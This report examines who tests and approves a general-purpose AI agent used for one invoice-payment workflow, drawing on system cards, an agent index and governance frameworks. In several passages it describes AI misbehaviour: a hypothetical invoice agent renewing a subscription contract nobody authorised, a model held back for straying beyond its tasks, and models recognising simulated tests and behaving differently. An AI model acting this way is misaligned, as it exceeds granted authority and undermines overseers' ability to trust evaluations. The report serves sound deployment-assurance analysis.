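# Who tests and approves a general AI agent for one business workflow

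## The parties, the agent and what "certify" means

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it carry out a task in several steps by acting on other systems, such as by reading a mailbox, looking up a record or sending a payment. Some companies buy general-purpose agents, which will attempt almost any kind of office work, and use them for a single workflow. A workflow is one business process, such as paying invoices, with its own inputs, rules, systems and exceptions.

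Somebody should test whether the agent can do the job before it goes live, and at least three parties could try. The model developer trained the underlying AI model. The agent-framework vendor ("vendor") supplies the software that turns the model into an agent. The deploying organisation ("deployer") is the company that puts the agent to work. Each may test something, but possibly none of them has tested this agent on this workflow. That gap is easy to miss because people use "certified" to mean at least four different things.

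This report uses an invented company as its example throughout. The company receives 400 invoices a day and has an agent handle them. Its written rules cover 392 of these. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, pays it if they agree, and sends it back if they don't. The other eight, or 2%, require judgement. For example, one includes a freight surcharge that nobody ordered, one comes from a supplier that changed its name after a merger, and another looks like a duplicate but could be the bill for the second half of a delivery. Over 250 working days, the company receives 2,000 such invoices a year. An agent that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still score 98%.

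### What the agent consists of

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four components: a model, a harness, tools and an environment. In its example, an agent files receipts from a business trip. The model can read a photograph of a hotel bill, but it cannot file the receipt without a connection to the expense system. The harness might include an instruction to flag every claim over $100. The agent's behaviour depends on all four components, so an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

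The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also counts controls as part of the agent, including the points at which a person must approve an action. That seems right for invoices, where the clerk who signs off a payment has as much influence as the model on what leaves the bank account. For the invoice company, it helps to think of the agent as having five layers.

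| Layer | In the invoice example | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the invoice and proposes the next step | Model developer |
| Harness | Feeds instructions and documents to the model, turns its output into actions, returns errors to it | Vendor, sometimes the developer or the deployer |
| Tools and credentials | Connections to the mailbox, the order database and the payment system, with a login for each | Vendor or other software firms supply the connections; the deployer grants the access |
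| Company data and rules | Supplier records, purchase orders, payment limits, the accounts manual | Deployer |
| Human supervisors | Clerks who approve payments and take over the odd cases | Deployer |

Writers define "harness" differently. Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under. This report follows OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, which uses it for the software layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The harness is different from the platform, which *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes as the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent. The invoice company signs a contract for a platform and may learn little about the harness inside it.

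One firm can hold more than one of the roles in the table's last column. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and only the leading American labs and some Chinese developers ran their own models, so the usual vendor builds on another company's model. OpenAI is an exception because it controls both the model and the software around it for its ChatGPT Agent. A company that writes its own agent and then uses it is both vendor and deployer.

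HubSpot's Breeze, a business platform on which customers build agents by filling in templates, is closer to what the invoice company would probably buy. It runs on OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplies the harness, and the customer configures the result. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent "a joint product of the platform and the business user", and they point out that neither side can fully see what the other contributed. The platform cannot foresee everywhere customers will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Merging two supplier roles in one firm removes the handover between them, but the handover to the deployer remains, because the deployer still holds the supplier records and the accounts manual and employs the clerks. OpenAI likewise says that even where a provider operates the platform and the harness, the customer decides which data the agent may reach, what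 authority it has and when a person must approve.

### How far a model's score carries over

All of this would matter less if a good model made a good agent in any harness. There is now a fair amount of evidence on whether it does, but that evidence doesn't clearly support either side.

In September 2026 the ARC Prize organisation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in a minimal harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The higher score also cost less to achieve.

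The same change of harness can help one model and hurt another. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra 31 when both ran in the OpenHands harness. In another harness, PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT 38. The transcripts suggest some mundane reasons for such differences. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs across two benchmarks hung on a command that never finished. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures, and it stopped 48 runs of the model Kimi K3 for repeatedly sending the same malformed edit.

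Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, fairly object that comparisons like these rarely run the same combination of model and harness twice to see how much the score varies by itself. They did so with seven models in three harnesses, mostly on software repair. Changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and rerunning the same combination altered about as many. On 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, one model scored between 87.0% and 88.8% in all three harnesses, reruns included. Among the exceptions, one model lost 8 to 9 points in one harness, apparently because that harness did not continue answers that had hit a length limit.

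By that measure, Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be noise, since Li and colleagues scored a single run of each task. A deficit of 19 tasks out of 63 is much harder to attribute to noise. So the harness sometimes matters enormously and sometimes hardly at all, and the deployer cannot tell from the model's score which case applies. The benchmarks also aren't much like the invoice job. Spreadsheet editing is perhaps the nearest, and there the harness made almost no difference. But on Li and colleagues' 12 business and finance tasks, a very small sample, Kimi K3 scored 12 points higher in one harness than in another. One can safely conclude from these studies that the thing to test is the model in its harness, with the tools and permissions it will actually have.

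### A general tool on a particular job

Older invoice software has a single purpose that its maker knows in advance. The maker can therefore specify what the program must do with an invoice, test it against that specification, and sell the same tested program to every customer. The program stops when an input falls outside its rules.

The maker of a general agent has no such description to test against. The index by Staufer and colleagues included only products that could handle under-specified instructions and adapt to new tasks, and it excluded products that serve a single domain. The same agent might sort job applications for one customer and chase late deliveries for another. Its intended use is not defined until a deployer writes the instructions, connects the payment system and decides which clerk approves what. By then the developer and the vendor have usually finished their own testing.

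A general agent given one job keeps its general abilities and may use them in ways that nobody listed. In a hypothetical case from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice processing depends on the service, so the agent tries to renew it. The company may be allowed to pay that vendor, and the amount may be within the limit, but renewing means entering into a contract, which nobody authorized the agent to do.

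OpenAI's guide compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would handle the same work. The employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to a superior. The software would stop because its rules don't cover renewal. The agent may treat renewal as a step towards the task and attempt the payment. The guide concludes that permission for each component of a payment does not amount to permission for the resulting business commitment.

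IMDA's framework distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The renewal was within the agent's action-space but wasn't part of its task. The agent would therefore pass a test that checked only the payment limit and the list of approved payees. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to the task and require independent approval before any new commitment. The deployer has to decide on both settings, whoever builds them.

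### Four things people call certification

If the invoice company's finance director asks whether the agent is "certified", the vendor could say yes and mean any of several things. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, sorts these meanings by who did the checking.

The vendor may use "certify" to refer to its own test report. ISO and IEC, the two standards bodies behind the vocabulary, call checking by the supplier a first-party activity, even when the supplier pays a consultant to do it under the supplier's control. If the supplier then issues a statement that the product meets specified requirements, it has made a declaration. A test report alone is not even a declaration. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains that testing produces information about a product, and that saying the product meets its requirements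 is a separate act.

The finance director may mean that the company itself must try the agent on its own invoices and decide whether to use it. This is the buyer's acceptance decision, and it should rest on an acceptance test, meaning a test against criteria that the company fixed in advance. In the standard vocabulary, this testing is a second-party activity because it is done by somebody with a user's interest in the product. The vocabulary has a term for the supplier's statement and another for the outsider's but, according to one of its notes, none for the buyer's. Here the buyer's statement would be that this agent may pay these invoices, and it is the statement that matters most to the company. A chart on StandardsPortal, an information site about standards, also lists the buyer under testing but enters "N/A" for the buyer under certification.

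In the strict sense, only an outside body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user can certify a system. The certificate means that a named system met a named standard at a given time, and its usefulness depends on what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is little help to a buyer who wants to know that the pot is electrically safe. Similarly, an agent's certificate could be valid but irrelevant if the standard covered how the vendor stores data and the buyer wanted to know how the agent handles duplicate invoices.

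A law may also require a conformity assessment before a product can be sold or used. ISO/IEC define conformity assessment only as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. The law sets the requirements and specifies who must demonstrate that the product meets them, and it may allow the supplier to do this alone. A product can therefore pass its conformity assessment without being checked by anyone other than its supplier. A statement of conformity, whoever issues it, does not by itself carry a contractual or legal guarantee.

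### Built to specification, or fit for the job

Engineers distinguish between verification, which is checking whether a product matches its specification, and validation, which is checking whether it suits the job. ISO/IEC makes a similar distinction, but mentions a use only in its definition of validation. Under its definitions, verification confirms that something is true, while validation confirms that it is plausible "for a specific intended use or application".

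A vendor can verify a lot about an agent without involving the invoice company. It can measure how often the agent copies the total correctly from a scanned page, confirm that the harness blocks payments above a set limit, and check that every action leaves a record. Validation requires the company's own invoices and rules, and someone who knows the correct answers. A general agent reaches the deployer with no specific intended use, so the vendor has nothing to validate it against.

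The subscription renewal shows how a product can pass one check and fail the other. The payment limit and the list of approved suppliers both worked as specified, but the agent still tried to do something the company had not authorised. The specification was incomplete, and adding a rule against new commitments would let verification catch the renewal from then on. Specifications improve this way, but the method does not work for the eight awkward invoices a day, because they are by definition the ones that the written rules leave open. Somebody who knows the company's business has to look at what the agent did with those invoices and judge whether it was right.

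## What model developers and agent vendors test before delivery

No supplier can judge the eight awkward invoices for the company, but suppliers do test a great deal before delivery. Model developers publish much of this work in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes how the developer evaluated it. Agent vendors publish far less, and most of it concerns security and data protection.

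### What a system card covers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released that September, starts with tests of abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic tested how much the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and decided to treat it as able to help with known weapons but not new ones. It also tested how far the model could replace Anthropic's researchers and how good it was at hacking.

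To test for misuse, Anthropic sent the model harmful requests, some in a single message and some spread over a conversation, and measured how often it responded harmlessly. It also checked whether the model refused harmless requests, since excessive refusals make a model less useful. The new model did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about tracking and surveillance.

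The part of the card most relevant to the invoice company covers the model's behaviour as an agent. One danger is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an attachment, hoping the agent will obey them. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test Anthropic reports, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

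An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by deleting the wrong file or exceeding its authority. Anthropic checks for this with an automated audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to overstep its boundaries. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but it acknowledges that the testing "still has limits".

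OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on prompt injection, whether the model respects warnings and restrictions, and its conduct in realistic work environments. One test of whether the model deceives users involves a broken search tool. An invoice agent could easily meet a similar failure. If it can't reach the delivery records, it should report that and not make up a delivery. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for the most dangerous abilities, covering biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

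The tests can stop a release. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its next Astra model because the agent didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. The hypothetical invoice agent that tried to renew a subscription had the same fault, but in Astra's case the developer found it before release.

A system card still differs greatly from an acceptance test, which needs a pass mark fixed in advance. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold is ultimately "a function of vibes". Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement, and Mowshowitz asks what biology score would have changed the outcome. Mowshowitz thinks most of these judgements turn out well, but the card gives a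 buyer no pass mark to apply to invoices.

| What the developer tests | What the invoice company can learn from it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether the model is generally able to read documents and operate software | Whether it applies the company's accounts manual correctly |
| Misuse | Whether the model tends to refuse a user who asks for help with something harmful | Whether it recognises a request as improper under the company's own rules |
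| Prompt injection | How well the model resists hidden instructions in the developer's test settings | Whether an instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF can reach the company's payment system |
| Unsafe actions | How often the model oversteps its limits in simulated work | Whether the company has set the right limits, and whether the agent keeps to them |

### What the developer has no way to test

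The last column is there because Anthropic and OpenAI don't have the company's tools, data, rules or exceptions. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests on Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, its programming tool, and in settings where the model operates a computer, without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Leaving those out is sensible for studying the model by itself. But the invoice company will run the model with safeguards, in a vendor's harness, with a login to the bank, so the model may behave better or worse than it did in the tests.

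A model's resistance to prompt injection can depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6, an older model, had a low failure rate against attacks sent directly through chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The higher failure rate is the relevant one for this company because invoices are outside content, and anyone who knows the address of the accounts mailbox can send one. Newer models may well do better, but the developer would still be testing them with its own attacks and tools.

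OpenAI has also tested its models on real tasks from its own work. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the internal use of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another of its models. The invoice company would need 135 working days to receive 54,000 invoices, and about 1,080 of them would be awkward. A simulation of that size is good evidence of how Astra behaves on OpenAI's coding work, but it doesn't show how the model handles a freight surcharge.

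Rules and exceptions are harder to supply than tools or data. A developer can test whether a model obeys a rule it is given, but not whether the company's accounts manual contains the rule the company needs. The manual has gaps that perhaps only the senior clerk knows about. If the purchasing manager agreed to a surcharge on an invoice by telephone and never wrote it down, no document that the developer, the vendor or the agent could read shows how to handle that invoice correctly.

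Models also increasingly recognise simulated tests, which weakens the results. Anthropic examined its audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of them, it found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a buyer can't correct for the effect. The audit is still useful, but it is weaker evidence about live work than the number of scenarios suggests.

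Outside testers fill some of these gaps, but not the one that matters most for a single business workflow. According to Anthropic's announcement, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It stated that it did not assess the model's alignment. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research did evaluate the alignment of GPT-6 Astra. A buyer who reads only that outsiders tested a model could easily assume the testing was broader than it was in either case.

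### What agent vendors disclose

The vendor is better placed than the model developer to test the agent because the vendor has the harness and the connectors. Outsiders can't easily tell how much testing vendors do. The most systematic attempt to find out is the AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026.

The researchers chose the 30 agents from 95 candidates and required each to be publicly available and usable without programming skills. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, including its approval requirements, its emergency stop and any testing by third parties. A second annotator reviewed every entry. They used only public information and correspondence with the developers, and ran no tests of their own. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

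Of the 1,350 fields, 227 were empty, mostly those on safety, evaluation and social impact. Each agent had eight such fields, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240. The 13 enterprise platforms, the kind of product the invoice company would buy, had the largest share of these fields empty, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the same paper, the count is two. All four come from companies that train their own models, and none is an enterprise workflow platform.

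Some of the 25 vendors may have done safety testing without publishing it. Staufer and colleagues record "none found" when they found nothing public and "none" when they could confirm that nothing existed, and they acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations. A vendor might also show its results to customers under a confidentiality agreement. The index excludes features of the underlying model, so a vendor that relies on OpenAI's system card gets no credit for it. This seems methodologically right to me, since a model's card is not a test of the agent.

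For most of these products, a buyer who relies on public documents has nothing to check and no grounds for assuming that a test took place. The index is current to 31 December 2025. Anthropic has since broadened its testing of agents, as the Opus 5.5 announcement shows, but it was already among the companies that published most, so its progress doesn't show whether the enterprise platforms have done the same.

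### Tests the vendor runs and tools it hands over

The index uses HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where customers build agents from templates, as its case study of an enterprise product. HubSpot hired a security firm, PacketLabs, to run a penetration test, in which hired attackers try to break into a system, but it published neither the method nor the results. HubSpot also holds compliance certifications and puts a protective layer called PurpleLlama around the model, but none of these measures checks whether an agent does its job correctly.

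The customer can build an agent, set its tool permissions and choose which actions need approval. Approval is required by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run in the background without approval. An invoice agent would probably start that way. Staufer and colleagues also found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent once it is running.

HubSpot's Breeze agents mostly act on internal databases and company tools, which limits the harm they can do outside the company. That protection weakens as soon as a customer connects a payment system, which happens after HubSpot has finished its tests.

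Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit divide the work in much the same way. They generally offer guardrails (filters or rules that block certain inputs or actions) as optional modules, and they publish little about built-in protections. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe guardrail options but don't describe sandboxing, which keeps an agent in an enclosed environment so its mistakes can't spread.

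A guardrail needs its own test. If the invoice company switches on a rule that blocks payments above €10,000, somebody still has to check whether the rule also catches two payments of €6,000 for the same delivery. The vendor's platform may also include a tool that runs the agent over a batch of examples and scores the results. This can save a lot of labour, but the tool can't test the agent on this workflow until the customer supplies the examples and the correct answers.

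### Why general scores transfer poorly

With so little evidence about the agent, a buyer may rely on the model's benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model underlying Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But on AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. The figures below come from the comparison on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

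| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.1, partial) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 81.5% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 53.9% |
| Knowledge work (AA-Briefcase, rubric score) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 61.8% |
| Knowledge work (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | not given |

Fable 5.2 scores almost eight points higher than Gemini on computer use but two and a half points lower on business workflows, so a buyer's choice between them would depend on which result the buyer used. The grading method can also change the ranking. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 when graders use a rubric (a list of criteria), but scores slightly lower on the benchmark's Elo rating, which is derived from head-to-head comparisons.

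Two models can also score about the same on one kind of office work and very differently on another. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on business workflows and Opus 5.5 scored 42.5%. On the AA-Briefcase rubric, GPT-6 Astra scored 52.0% and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%. Neither benchmark consists of this company's invoices, so the similar scores on business workflows are no reason to expect the two models to handle those invoices equally well.

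An overall score is an average weighted by how often each kind of task occurs, and a benchmark's mix of tasks differs from the buyer's. Suppose an agent handles 99% of routine invoices correctly and half of the awkward ones. It scores 98% on the company's mix, where 2% of invoices are awkward, but 74.5% on a benchmark where half are. At 400 invoices a day, the agent gets four awkward ones wrong every working day, or 1,000 a year. The buyer can't see this from either overall score unless somebody reports the two groups separately.

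Benchmarks also tend to use tasks whose answers an outsider can mark. An outsider often can't tell what the right answer is for an invoice that needs judgement, so even a large benchmark is likely to contain few of these invoices.

### Whether better models need less local testing

The finance director might reply that the need for this testing is temporary. Models are improving quickly, and a good enough one should handle invoices as a competent new clerk would, without a special test for each employer. There is evidence for this. Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 on every benchmark in Anthropic's comparison, ten weeks after the earlier model's release. It scored 20 points higher on business workflows and more than doubled the earlier model's score on the Remote Labor Index.

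A generally better model also improves on specific kinds of work, but the size of the improvement is much less predictable. The same upgrade added 20 points on business workflows and fewer than six on computer use. A company that knew only that the new model was better could reasonably expect fewer mistakes, but it couldn't predict how many would remain.

A better model should also be able to handle some of the eight awkward invoices. If a supplier has changed its name after a merger, a capable agent with the right access can look up the merger. If a bill looks like a duplicate, the agent can check whether the goods came in two deliveries. The unordered freight surcharge is different if the company has never decided whether to accept such charges. A better model may guess the company's preference correctly more often, but it has no authority to settle the matter. Only by looking at its own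 invoices can the company find out how many exceptions a better model could resolve and how many need a decision from the company.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily stay within its limits better. Opus 5.5 was less likely than its predecessors to overstep its boundaries, but OpenAI held back its next Astra model because the model did not stay within its tasks. A buyer therefore can't assume that an upgraded model will keep to its permissions as well as the old one did.

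Some failures come from the product rather than the model. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's card on an exercise in which scientists worked with Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought that without the model, the task would have been impossible in the 16 hours available. But the teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to "specific product surfaces and tool use". A stronger model in the same product might run into the same problems.

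The finance director is probably right about the routine work. If a model has read millions of invoices elsewhere without trouble, the company can spend less time checking whether it copies totals correctly and more on permissions and exceptions. But rare errors are harder to find. An agent that gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong will make about two mistakes in a five-day week, and a trial on 50 invoices has roughly a 95% chance of finding no mistakes.

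## How industry frameworks and contracts divide the testing

Finding an error that occurs once in 1,000 invoices takes a trial of far more than 50, and someone has to be responsible for running it. Cloud computing suppliers settled a similar question with "shared responsibility", a published list of the supplier's duties and the customer's. The split depends on what the customer rents. A supplier that rents out bare servers looks after the building, the hardware and the network, while the customer looks after whatever it installs. If the supplier rents out a finished application, it looks after almost everything, though the customer still decides who may log in and what data to enter.

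### Why the cloud boundary fits agents imperfectly

A line like that works when each side can secure its own part separately, but an agent can fail even when each maker can show that its component met its specification. Suppose one of the invoice company's suppliers merges with another firm, and the merged firm's new billing system resends an invoice that the company has already paid. The model reads the invoice correctly. The purchase order and the delivery record match, since the goods did arrive. The connector to the payment system looks for earlier payments to this supplier and correctly finds none, because the merged firm has a new supplier number. The amount is under the limit, so the company pays twice.

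OpenAI's security guide lists this kind of failure among the things to test for, describing it as approved capabilities that combine into an unintended business effect. It recommends reviewing each capability alone and then in combination. For example, an agent that can read confidential records and send external email could leak those records, which neither permission alone would allow. OpenAI wants tests of such combinations to be "first-class security tests", but a list that divides duties by component has no obvious place for them.

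### CoSAI's five layers

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to adapt the cloud idea. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is a project of the standards organisation OASIS, and its governing board approved the framework on 26 May 2026. The framework has five layers, compared with three in existing cloud models for AI, and names the accountable parties for each layer and the evidence they should hold.

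| CoSAI layer | In the invoice example | Accountable parties | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Rules on what the agent may pay; staff training | Deployer | AI policy, risk register, training records, audit reports |
| Information | Supplier records and purchase orders | Deployer, model developer | Privacy assessments, records of where data came from |
| Application | The invoice agent and its connections | Application developer, agent vendor | Design documents, safety tests, tests of the human override |
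| Platform | The service that runs the agent and the model | Platform provider, model developer | Security audit reports, guardrail settings |
| Model | The underlying model | Model developer | Model cards, red-team reports |

Three of the layers have two accountable parties, but CoSAI's rule is that each component within a layer should have exactly one. That party answers for the result, though others may do or support the work.

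CoSAI illustrates the rule with a prompt injection attack on a customer-service chatbot that exposes personal data. The model developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers' systems from one another, and the application developer for the guardrails and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deployer is accountable for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could access. This division is better than having the model developer blame the configuration while the application team blames the model. However, it assigns repairs after a failure, which is easier than deciding who should have tested the whole system beforehand.

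Who does what also depends on the product. With a managed application, such as ServiceNow's AI agents, the provider designs the application and its safety systems, while the customer configures it and supplies the business rules and workflow design. With an agent platform, such as CrewAI Enterprise, the provider supplies a catalogue of tools and the software that coordinates agents. The customer defines the agent's workflow and boundaries, chooses and configures the tools, and writes the rules for when a person steps in. CoSAI lists responsibility for the business layer as shared for a managed application and as the customer's for an agent platform.

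CoSAI makes the "application developer" accountable for an application's safety systems, its data connections and the security of its integrations. If the invoice company buys a finished agent, the vendor is the application developer. If someone in the finance department assembles the agent on a platform, that role probably falls to the invoice company itself, which may not think of itself as a developer.

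The rule of one accountable party is also hard to apply. In CoSAI's description of roles, the agent vendor has primary responsibility for safety controls on tool use, and the application developer has a supporting role. In its matrix for the application layer, the application developer is accountable for safety systems and the agent vendor supports. A €10,000 payment limit is both a control on a tool and part of the application's safety systems, so the description and the matrix assign it primarily to different companies. CoSAI's summary matrix also marks most layers of both products as "shared" on the customer's side, meaning that each party has complementary duties. Somebody at the invoice company would have to go through these duties with the vendor one at a time.

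### Who attacks the agent, and who tests the workflow

CoSAI lists adversarial testing at the model, platform and application levels. At each level, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) tries known attack methods.

Model-level testing clearly belongs to model developers, who are the main stakeholders at that layer, and CoSAI expects at least red-team results from them. At the platform level, CoSAI lists a red-team test of the AI system between the duties of platform providers and those of agent vendors, but assigns it to neither. The evidence for this layer includes audit reports and settings but no red-team report. CoSAI also lists an application-level test without assigning it to anyone. The natural candidate is the application developer, who is accountable for the security of the integrations and could be either the vendor or the invoice company.

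Even if all three tests had firm owners, they would cover attacks only. Nobody attacked the company that paid the merged supplier twice.

No row in CoSAI's framework assigns an end-to-end test of the business workflow. The closest entries are in its appendix on evidence. Where a person approves the agent's plans, deployers must collect evidence that the approval step works, and CoSAI asks for quarterly tests of the override that lets a person intervene. Those tests would show that a clerk receives the request and can stop the payment, but not whether the agent was right to propose it. The minimum evidence for an agent vendor is documents on the agent's behaviour and the override, plus a SOC 2 Type II report (an outside auditor's report on the vendor's controls). It includes no results from tests of the agent's work. CoSAI's implementation plan schedules a month of "validation and testing",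 but the exercises mainly check whether the division of responsibilities works, for instance by rehearsing an incident with vendors.

The gap is understandable, because CoSAI is a security coalition and presents the framework as a guide to who is accountable, for use alongside other frameworks that define what to achieve. It also leaves detailed evidence requirements to a companion workbook. The gap is easy to fill, because CoSAI states its principle for each activity as well as each component, and testing the invoice workflow is an activity. If the company noticed that the row for this testing was missing, it could add one and name itself as the accountable party.

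### OpenAI's deployment types

OpenAI's guide, from August 2026, divides responsibility by who runs the agent. With an enterprise-managed agent, the company runs the software on its own controlled infrastructure and manages credentials and access, while the model developer only processes the requests sent to the model. With a platform-managed agent, the provider runs the platform and the harness, and takes on much of the responsibility for securing the service and keeping its customers separate. If the platform stores the login to the payment system, the provider has to protect that login and enforce the limits on its use. The company still has to constrain, configure and validate the access it grants.

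Many deployments mix the two. A provider might run the harness in its own data centre while the connector to the order database runs on the invoice company's servers. OpenAI points out that such a connector does not become the provider's responsibility just because a remote agent sends the request. The company therefore has to find out where each component runs, because knowing who sold it the agent doesn't settle who is responsible.

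The guide is more useful than CoSAI's framework on what to test. Under it, companies should check that chains of actions stay within the task, that text from an outside document can't authorise a sensitive action, and that a control stops the effect in the system where it would occur. Before giving an agent more reach, security teams should write down how it could fail or be abused. OpenAI concedes that customers may not be able to see parts of a provider's infrastructure, and tells security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply about the controls it operates.

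These are still boundary tests, which check whether the agent can do something it shouldn't. Paying the merged supplier's invoice is within the agent's task, the supplier is genuine and the amount is allowed, so a security team could run every test in the guide and miss the mistake. The guide's readers are heads of security, who probably don't know how the company treats a freight surcharge.

### Singapore's framework

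IMDA's framework comes closest to calling for the test the invoice company needs. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched the first version at Davos in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA issued version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

The new version's description of the supply chain separates platform providers, which supply the environment in which agents run, from system providers or app developers, which build the agent. It also treats model developers, tool suppliers, the deployer and end users as separate roles.

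IMDA recommends testing before deployment whether the agent completes the whole task accurately, follows the company's procedures and sends cases for human approval when it should. It also recommends checking whether the agent calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and how it handles errors and edge cases. Testers should examine the entire workflow in conditions as close to live use as is safe, and repeat the tests because an agent may act differently on the same input. Such a test could have caught the double payment if it had included the merged supplier's invoice.

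However, IMDA addresses all of this to "organisations" and doesn't divide it among the supply-chain roles it describes. The framework is for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, so it is most naturally read as making the deployer responsible for ensuring that the testing happens. A vendor that builds invoice agents could read the same text and conclude that its tests on sample invoices had covered the workflow.

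In IMDA's example of how a deploying company can divide the work, product teams, such as product managers and software engineers, test the agent before launch, and the cybersecurity team red-teams it. The accounts clerks would be "users", who attend training, follow the rules and report problems. This division suits a software company, but in the invoice company the senior clerk may be the only person who can tell whether the agent handled a surcharge correctly, and under IMDA's example that clerk would have no part in testing before launch.

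A case study in the framework has a similar gap, because it doesn't expressly assign testing before launch to anyone. PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft sections of internal reports, names a use-case owner who answers for responsible use, a risk team that advises on controls, a technical team that builds and monitors the application, and specialists who review each draft. The technical team presumably tests the application during development, and a specialist reads every draft before anyone relies on it. An agent that pays invoices without review would not have that second check.

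In another case study, the deployer, the Singapore property company City Developments, identified data leakage as a key risk of its internal agent, and the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested for it. Knovel used seven user accounts and covered four areas of the business. For example, a tester logged in with access only to property data would ask indirectly about a hotel's revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. A deployer can hire another firm to run the tests, but only City Developments could say which users were entitled to see which data.

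The table applies the three documents to the invoice agent.

| Test | CoSAI | OpenAI's guide | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model resist known attacks? | Model developer | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| Is the platform secure? | Platform provider, as owner of the layer | Whoever operates it | Deployer asks the vendor for disclosures and security features |
| Does the approval step work? | Application developer builds it; invoice company collects the evidence | Invoice company | "Organisations" |
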